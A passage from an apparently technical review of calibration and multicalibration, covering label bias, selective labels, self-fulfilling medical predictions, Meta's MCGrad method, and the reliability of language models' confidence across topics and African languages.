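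Omniprediction alone guarantees much less about the predictions. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor's average prediction can be far from the base rate. Suppose half of all cases have the outcome, but no rule in the class can distinguish them from the rest. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is then an omnipredictor. If a more powerful model raises the prediction to 1 for exactly the cases that have the outcome, decisions can only improve, so it is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 0.75 when the base rate is 0.5, and none of the cases with a prediction of 0.5 have the outcome.

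A developer who shows only that a model leads to good decisions for many users has not shown that its predictions are right on average, either overall or in any subgroup. Loss outcome indistinguishability rules out such average errors if the competing rules include a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that it then requires forms of both calibration and multiaccuracy.

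Recalibration can also serve many users at once. In 2025, Gopalan and colleagues studied the calibration decision loss, the largest average reduction in loss that any user could achieve by adjusting the predictions before acting on them. In the umbrella example, correcting the 5% forecast to 20% would reduce a user's loss by 0.10 on each of those days. If users may adjust predictions in any way, no finite sample is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss reliably. Allowing only adjustments that change gradually with the prediction does not solve this problem.

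Estimation becomes possible if the only adjustments allowed are those that never reverse the order of the predictions. Isotonic regression then does about as well as the best such adjustment for every user's loss function, so a developer can recalibrate a model without knowing how its users weigh different mistakes.

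## What calibration in every subgroup still cannot detect

Every test described so far, from the reliability diagram to outcome indistinguishability, compares predictions with recorded outcomes. A model can pass them all in every subgroup and still harm people if the records measure the wrong outcome, if some people's outcomes are missing, if the predictions themselves changed the outcomes, or if nobody collected the information needed to distinguish members of the same group.

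### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Label bias means that the recorded outcome Y departs from the outcome of interest, Y*, by different amounts in different groups. Among the members of group g who receive the prediction v,

E[Y* − v | g, v] = E[Y − v | g, v] + E[Y* − Y | g, v].

Calibration within the group makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is the error in the label, and nobody can calculate it from records of Y alone.

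US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used score in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The score did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a stand-in for their need for care.

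The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need.

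Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model.

| Label | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
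| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues also report a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that came from a simulation rather than a new label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

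The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Arrest records have a similar flaw, because an arrest depends on the police as well as the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) shows that even for violent crimes, the likelihood of arrest varies with the offender's race. A score like COMPAS could therefore be fair as a prediction of rearrest but unfair as a prediction of reoffending.

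Suppose 40% of defendants reoffend in each of two equally large neighbourhoods, but the police arrest 50% of reoffenders in the first and 25% in the second. A model calibrated to arrests in both neighbourhoods predicts 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A model that ignores the neighbourhood predicts 0.15 for everyone, which is miscalibrated for arrests in both but gives equally risky defendants the same score. Requiring calibration within each neighbourhood would therefore make the predictions less fair.

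Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can also make predictions of the true outcome less accurate. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is still more likely to be arrested again. If location has little effect on offending, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. In a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, a model that predicted costs from current health alone found more high-need patients than one that also used past costs and demographics.

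To detect label bias, an auditor needs a separate measurement of the outcome of interest, but a sample of people may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the problem with the cost label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, by comparing it with other labels. Crime is harder to measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how often people really speed, but most offences leave no such record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions to see how much the conclusions change.

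### When some people's outcomes are missing

A lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts, and a court sees reoffending only among the defendants it releases. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which ones anyone can observe. Corbett-Davies and Goel define calibration in terms of the share of defendants who would reoffend if released, and nobody can observe that share for defendants who stay in jail.

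Suppose two groups of 1,000 loan applicants look identical on paper. In each group, 500 applicants have steady work and a default risk of 0.1, and the other 500 have no steady work and a risk of 0.4, but the application form doesn't ask about work. Loan officers interview the applicants in group A and accept 400 of those with steady work and 100 of the others. They hold no interviews in group B and accept half of the applicants at random.

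| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default if accepted | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Defaults among accepted applicants | 80 of 500 (16%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Would have defaulted among refused applicants | 170 of 500 (34%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

A model trained on the accepted applicants predicts a default risk of 0.16 for group A and 0.25 for group B, and it is calibrated within both groups on every outcome the lender has observed. If the lender replaces its officers with this model and a cut-off of 0.20, it accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although the groups are equally risky. The lender expects 160 defaults in group A but gets 250. With the earlier gain of 1 unit per repaid loan and loss of 4 units per default, it loses 250 units instead of making the 200 it expected.

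*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model only on people with known outcomes can be highly misleading, especially when measuring fairness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found this problem in tests of lending models on approved applicants.

Some statistical corrections give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such weights with a model of the outcome. These methods usually assume that, among people with the same recorded information, the decision was unrelated to the outcome. That assumption holds for group B but not for group A, where the officers used what they learned in interviews.

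Selection can even reverse the ranking of patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who later had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. When the team applied them to 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUROCs for major cardiovascular events within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

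The likely explanation is that doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, suggests heart disease. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. The two AUROCs measure different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG still reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in the untested patients. In a simulation, the reversal occurred even when the predicted risks were exactly right for everyone tested, so a calibration check on those patients would not have revealed the problem. Weights based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal, but including the doctors' other information in the weights did.

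Outcomes for people whom earlier decisions excluded would reveal the problem. Schubert and colleagues used later cardiovascular events. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. To see how applicants at the margin of approval repay, they also used the fact that US banks lend more freely just before certain regulatory examinations. A lender could get more direct evidence by accepting a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

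### When predictions change the outcome

A prediction that influences treatment also influences the outcome that people later use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only patients with longer predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, but they are the ones who benefit from radiotherapy.

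The next table adds invented numbers, with equally many patients of each type.

| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted six-month survival | 40% | 60% | |
| Observed survival when everyone is treated | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Observed survival when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the AUROC improves because the model had already ranked these patients lower. A calibration check detects the change, since the predicted survival probability of 0.4 is now 0.2 too high. But if the hospital then recalibrates the model, the prediction falls to 0.2 and the model passes every later calibration check in both groups. The lower prediction also makes withholding treatment look more justified.

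Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each type of patient it distinguishes, either their treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect their average outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic.

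This conclusion is slightly too strong, because it is based only on the predicted outcome. Stopping a treatment that does not prolong life can spare patients its side effects. An unchanged average can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose treatment raises the chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.6 for half the patients of one type and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 for the other half. If doctors stop treating this type, average survival remains 0.5 and the predictions remain calibrated, but the half that treatment helped become 20 percentage points less likely to survive. Multicalibration could reveal this only if somebody had recorded what distinguishes the two halves.

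Good models can also fail the calibration check. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the predictions will turn out too high. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was helping to save lives.

Self-fulfilling predictions are also hard to learn from. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of these patients would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the patient would have died anyway, because acting on it changes how the death comes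 about.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited life support or the patient had suffered another crisis, such as organ failure. At least three experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Two models had the same AUROC of 0.88 among patients with known outcomes, but for the other patients, one model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average and the other's by 5. The model closer to the experts had a much worse Brier score on the known outcomes, 0.41 compared with 0.12. The experts' estimates show how much the usual measures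 leave uncertain, but they cannot establish which model is right, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to limit treatment.

The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such a trial over comparing outcomes before and after deployment, because other changes in care can distort that comparison.

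### When the available information suits another group

The lender in an earlier example ignored one group's credit histories, but often the histories themselves are missing or short. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. The AUROC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

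Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would close the gap. Training a separate model for each group and giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training both made little difference, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of variables. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of the gap. The remainder was concentrated among people with no record of default. They attribute this remainder to differences in how defaults are reported and in how predictable default is.

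By one estimate, equally precise scores would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval rates. Less precise scores can also persist, because people who cannot get a loan have fewer chances to build the record that would help them get one later.

Predictions based on thin credit files can still be calibrated in every group that the data can define. Estimates of grouping loss also use only recorded information, so they do not reveal what the files are missing. If one group's AUROC is lower, a lender could collect new information, such as rent payment history, for a sample of applicants and test whether it separates those who repay from those who default.

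### Whether these are faults of the data

A defender of calibration can reply that these are faults of the data. The theorems about multicalibration apply to whatever outcome and population the developer supplies, so these faults don't contradict them. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves stress that the remedy for label bias is a better label rather than a new statistical technique.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it also means that good calibration alone cannot justify using a score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that some medical guidelines and reviews treat predictive performance as enough reason to adopt a model.

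Most of these records contain no mistakes, so "faults of the data" is also a misleading description. Even if the hospital's costs, the lender's defaults and the cancer patients' deaths were all recorded perfectly, there would still be errors from treating cost as need, accepted applicants as typical of all applicants, and survival without treatment as a reason not to treat. Correcting these errors requires choosing a different outcome to predict, lending to people the lender would have refused, or running a trial.

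## What correcting for multicalibration achieves in practice

Correcting a model for multicalibration can go wrong even when the recorded outcomes are the right ones. The original algorithm needs a list of groups and slows down as the list grows. It can also overfit, correcting errors that exist only in the sample. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid these problems. Hundreds of models at Meta now use this method.

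### Finding groups from a list of features

Many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups a model should protect. With MCGrad, they instead list features, such as age and country, and the algorithm trains gradient-boosted decision trees on them. Each tree uses a few yes-or-no questions to sort cases into regions, then raises or lowers the log-odds of every case in a region. Each new tree targets the errors left by earlier ones.

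The trees also receive the model's own prediction as an input. They can therefore pick out a region such as "under 30, in France, with a prediction between 0.6 and 0.7", which is the kind of set that multicalibration covers. If f₀ is the original model and f₁ the corrected one, a well-trained set of trees achieves

E[h(X, f₀(X))(Y − f₁(X))] ≈ 0

for every region h that a tree can describe. This is almost the definition of multicalibration, but it groups people by their old prediction and measures the error of their new one. People with different old predictions can end up with the same new one, and their residuals need not average zero. MCGrad therefore runs another round with f₁ as the input, and so on. Once a further round leaves the predictions unchanged, the model is multicalibrated on the training data.

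Each round also makes the model more flexible, so after too many rounds it would fit chance patterns. MCGrad sets aside part of the data and checks the log loss on it after each round. Log loss is higher the less probability the model gave to what happened. When a round raises the log loss, MCGrad discards that round and stops. If this happens in the first round, the original model stays unchanged.

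Using predictions as an input creates another problem. Among 200 people with a true risk of 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that nobody has the outcome, and a tree could then lower their predictions to almost zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of f(1 − f) over the cases in a region to be at least 20, where f is the prediction for each case. If the predictions are 0.005, a region needs about 4,000 cases to reach that minimum.

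### Results on public data and at Meta

Tax and colleagues compared four methods on 11 public datasets with between 11,079 and 3.2 million cases, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, first across a very large set of automatically generated groups and then across a short list of groups from earlier research. The table shows the average reduction in this measure.

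| Method | Information about groups | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | Features only | 56% | 54% |
| A single round of shallow trees | Listed groups | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | Listed groups | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | None | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad outperforms other methods mainly on groups that nobody listed. It had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for these generated groups, but on only 5 for the listed groups, where the single round of trees did almost as well on average. The repeated rounds also mattered, since limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled its error on six datasets. On four of the large census datasets, it ran for 20 to 35 rounds.

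The team then tested MCGrad on 27 models in use at Meta. Each A/B test split live traffic between the existing model, which already used Platt scaling, and a version with MCGrad. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform, the team compared models with and without MCGrad on test data, in two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
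|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 | 65 |
| Lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Higher AUROC | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| Lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| ECE change at the 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

The typical gain in log loss is small, but AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, also improves. Platt scaling cannot change that order, so MCGrad must have used information in the features that the original models had missed.

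The large reductions in ECE are less impressive because the models on the second platform had not been recalibrated before, and Platt scaling alone might have achieved part of the reduction. The last row shows that the safeguards can fail. When Tax and colleagues inspected some of the worst cases, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

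All these deployment figures are overall measures. They are good evidence that the correction improves predictions at Meta, but they don't show how much it reduced errors in particular groups. The group-level evidence comes from the public datasets.

### When ordinary training is enough

An earlier and broader test was less favourable to multicalibration algorithms. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran them more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the data. The correction usually needs labelled cases held out from training, so they compared it with training the model on all the available data without the correction.

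The next table shows the worst group's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, for predictions of medical visits from a US survey. The newer algorithm comes from a family that treats multicalibration as a two-player game.

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
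| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved their worst group. The last two were poorly calibrated and improved a great deal, although isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement for naive Bayes. The original algorithm gave the same result for every model, probably because its best setting used all the data for the correction and the original model contributed nothing. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the neural network with ordinary training.

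This pattern held for most of the tabular data. The main exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where the correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the three better models. For the neural network, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but accuracy was highest when 10% did. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%.

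The correction helped more with images and text. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. For a language model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the original algorithm reduced it only to 0.043.

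Tax and colleagues write that their results contradict two of these findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that developers may have to trade accuracy for multicalibration. The two studies agree more than this suggests. MCGrad reduced the error measure by only 3% on the medical survey, with 11,079 cases, and by 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000. The 93% reduction came from a dataset of 3.2 million cases, far larger than any of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets. Statistical evidence also grows with the number of cases. An error of one percentage point is much easier to detect among a million people than among 1,000, so a large reduction in the evidence can correspond to a small change in the predictions.

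MCGrad changes the conclusion for large datasets and for groups that nobody has listed. It also needs much less tuning. Hansen and colleagues found that the best settings for the older algorithms varied so much between datasets that finding them could take hours. MCGrad uses one set of defaults, which the Meta team chose by testing on 35 internal datasets.

The earlier finding still holds for small tabular datasets. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) repeated part of the comparison on four of the same datasets. Correcting models trained on complete labels did not always reduce the error, partly because there was often little error to correct.

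A model that performs well overall can still predict poorly for some groups. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest often predicted more accurately than a linear model but had larger average errors in some groups. Leaving the group characteristics out of the data increased the linear model's group errors. The PREVENT equations carry the same risk because they leave out race. Ye and Li also found that continuing the correction for too long can worsen overall predictions, so stopping early matters for their method too.

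A developer should therefore measure the errors in each group before holding back data to correct them. Isotonic regression is a sensible first attempt because it is fast and needs no tuning. If a group still has a large error, correcting it further depends on having enough cases from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 0.5% has 50 members. A correction set with 40% of the data would contain about 20 of them, an average of two for each of ten prediction levels.

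Reusing the training data for the correction avoids having to hold data back, but it is risky. Hansen and colleagues found that it sometimes worked about as well as using held-out data, but on the credit dataset it increased the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

### Confidence in language models' answers

With language models, the groups can be types of questions or answers instead of people. Ye and Li describe a method from 2024 that corrects estimates of whether an answer is false. It groups the questions by clustering numerical representations of their text or by having a language model label them. Hansen and colleagues note that this method, too, needed early stopping because of weaknesses in the standard algorithm.

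Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that errors can still cancel within a topic. They studied Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After a correction by topic, the average confidence on one set of computer-security questions was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50% were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not.

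The percentages imply 17 correct answers out of 34 in the first case and 48 out of 53 in the second. The size of the gap is uncertain because these numbers are small and Fedorova and colleagues chose the example as an illustration. They therefore tested the idea on four sets of questions. A language model read each piece of reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Its answers defined new groups for the correction. The table shows the Brier scores on questions not used to fit the correction.

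| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration of all answers together accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, which supports Hansen and colleagues' advice to try simple methods first. However, using both kinds of group reduced the Brier score by a further 18% to 26%.

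On three of the four datasets, correcting by reasoning group improved the Brier score more than correcting by topic did. Correcting by reasoning alone also gave better calibration within topics than correcting all answers together. In all six topics that Fedorova and colleagues show in detail, the highest confidence values were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not, so the same correction could help in all six.

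The correction requires only that the written reasoning be related to the model's errors, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Because the correction does not train the model, it creates no pressure for the model to omit signs of doubt from its reasoning. But a developer still needs labelled answers to questions like those users will ask.

Multicalibration can also correct language models that judge other models' answers. A judge that favours longer answers, for example, will overestimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as calibration errors within groups of comparisons. On five datasets, its correction reduced known biases and improved the judges' performance.

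### Using a model on a different population

A multicalibrated model can remain accurate when the mix of cases changes. Let ω(X) be how much more common cases like X are in the new population than in the old one. If the risk for each kind of case stays the same, the average residual in the new population is

E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[ω(X)(Y − f(X))].

If ω is a weighted sum of groups in the group class, multiaccuracy makes the right-hand side close to zero. Otherwise, errors that cancelled in the old population may not cancel in the new one. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the prediction of 0.5 was 0.12 too low at a clinic where ω was 1.6 for the higher-risk group and 0.4 for the other. A model that was right on average in each group would also have been right on average at that clinic.

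This property is useful for estimating prevalence, the share of a population that belongs to some category. Suppose researchers use a language model to count hostile posts. The standard method corrects the count for the model's known error rates:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Assume that half of plain posts and half of sarcastic posts are hostile. The model flags 90% of hostile plain posts, 50% of hostile sarcastic posts, and 10% of harmless posts. With equal numbers of plain and sarcastic posts, the true positive rate is 70%. If the researchers apply this rate in a country where 80% of posts are sarcastic, the model flags 34% of posts, and the formula gives a hostile share of (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 40% instead of the true 50%. Probabilities that were right on average for plain and sarcastic posts separately would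 give 50% with either mix of posts.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates under shifts of this kind. In their simulation, standard methods' error grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's error stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced error when they estimated employment in different US states and when a language model classified political texts from four countries. They stress that the calibration data must cover the main characteristics on which the populations may differ. In the example, somebody would need to know that sarcasm matters and have labelled examples of it.

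Ye and Li reach a similar conclusion for a broad family of multicalibration methods. How well a corrected model transfers depends on how closely the functions it learned can represent ω. Small groups are a particular risk, because an error within one hardly affects the old population's average but can greatly affect the new population's if the group is much larger there.

None of this helps if the relationship between the characteristics and the outcome changes, for instance because people start using a harmless word as an insult. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after such a change. Fedorova and colleagues tested corrections for language models' confidence on benchmarks other than the one that supplied the data. Each correction worked best on its own benchmark, but those that used reasoning groups transferred well. This may be because signs of doubt in the reasoning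 are related to errors in similar ways across many kinds of question.

### Correcting a model without complete labels

Collecting outcomes for a correction can be expensive. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate group errors from weaker information, such as a sample of people known to have the outcome and a sample of the whole population without labels. If π is the base rate, then for a group c,

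E[c(X)(Y − f(X))] = π × E[c(X) | Y = 1] − E[c(X) f(X)].

The first term on the right uses only the known cases, and the second needs no labels. We can check a particular prediction level by taking both averages over only the group members with that prediction.

Suppose 10% of a population has a disease. One group makes up 20% of the population and 30% of the known cases, and its average prediction is 12%. The group's true rate is 0.10 × 0.30/0.20 = 15%, so its predictions are on average three percentage points too low. This error can also be estimated from two unlabelled samples if they come from populations that differ only in how common the disease is and both base rates are known.

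Futami and Ishida tested the approach by hiding labels in public datasets. With either kind of sample, the estimated errors were mostly close to those calculated from complete labels. A third approach uses known cases together with each person's estimated probability of having the outcome. It was less reliable because the estimated probabilities contained errors.

Corrections based on weak labels often reduced the true group errors, even for models trained on complete labels. In tests on photographs and online comments, the corrections did this without much loss of accuracy. Platt scaling, fitted to the same weak labels, was again highly competitive.

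In these tests, the researchers knew how they had hidden the labels, an advantage that real applications may lack. If a hospital believed the base rate was 12% instead of 10%, it would estimate the group's rate at 18%. The method also assumes that the known cases are typical of all cases. If doctors diagnose the disease less often in this group, the group might make up only 20% of the known cases. The estimated rate would then be 10%, and the correction would lower predictions that were already too low.

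## How well language models' confidence holds across languages and users

The language of a question is easy to record, which makes it a natural group for a calibration check. Language models' confidence is a much better guide to whether an answer is right in some languages than in others. Developers can measure that confidence in three ways:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. For a multiple-choice question, the developer reads off the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them to add up to 1. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.
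- Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "probably".
- Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model answers.

Confidence is often used for deferral, where the system answers a question if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself.

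Letting a model defer questions when its confidence is low can reduce the overall error rate but widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two groups, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well in group A but poorly in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if the model answers everything | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
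| Wrong answers if it defers when unsure | 3 of 60 (5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |

The overall error rate falls by almost half, but the gap between the groups doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, credit Jones and colleagues (2021) with showing that deferral based on confidence can widen gaps between groups this way.

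### Confidence in 16 African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions per language, which professional translators adapted from an English benchmark. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

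| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 35% |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Grimbly then calculated the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those where its confidence was highest, while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. The average was 7.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1% to 10.4%. The share was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most languages.

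Low accuracy explains only part of this fall in coverage. Suppose a model is right on 70% of English questions and 35% of African-language ones. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, then out of 1,000 African-language questions it could answer the 350 it gets right and another 150 it gets wrong, for an error rate of 30%. Low accuracy alone would therefore limit coverage to 50%. In Grimbly's data this limit was 50.8%, and poor ranking accounts for the further fall to 7.6%.

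Recalibration left this share unchanged. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, reduced the ECE in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage on the data held out for this test was 7.5% both before and after, because the adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Anyone who saw only the new ECE would think the problem had gone away. Even the 7.6% was calculated in hindsight, using the same answers to choose the threshold and to measure the error rate, whereas a real system has to choose its threshold in advance.

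The other kinds of confidence were no better. Stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability in African languages, but not in English. Most of this difference remained when Grimbly looked only at the 73% of African-language questions where the two prompts led to the same answer, so differences in the answers could explain only part of it. With agreement among repeated answers as the measure of confidence, the three models tested could not answer any African-language questions at their English error rate.

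### Weaker confidence or harder questions

An AUROC of 0.60 could mean that the models' confidence works less well in African languages, or that the questions are harder for the models in those languages. Confidence may rank answers poorly on hard questions in any language.

Suppose a model answers 100 English questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. It has a confidence of 0.9 on every easy question and gets them all right. It has a confidence of 0.5 on every hard question and gets half of them right. The AUROC over all 100 questions is 0.83, but only because the confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Among the hard questions alone, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

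Grimbly therefore compared the African languages with a different set of English questions. Each question's difficulty was the share of about 5,200 other models that got its English version wrong.

| English questions in the comparison | English AUROC minus African AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.216 |
| Only the hardest, chosen so that accuracy matches | −0.015 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones so that accuracy matches | 0.001 |
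| Questions of equal English difficulty | 0.191 |

Matching on accuracy nearly removes the gap because English confidence also ranks answers poorly on the English questions that remain. On the hardest tenth of the questions, the English AUROC was only 0.54. When Grimbly instead discarded right English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the gap stayed at about 0.22, so having fewer right answers does not cause the gap by itself. In the example with 100 questions, discarding answers this way would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the discarded answers would be a random mix of easy and hard ones.

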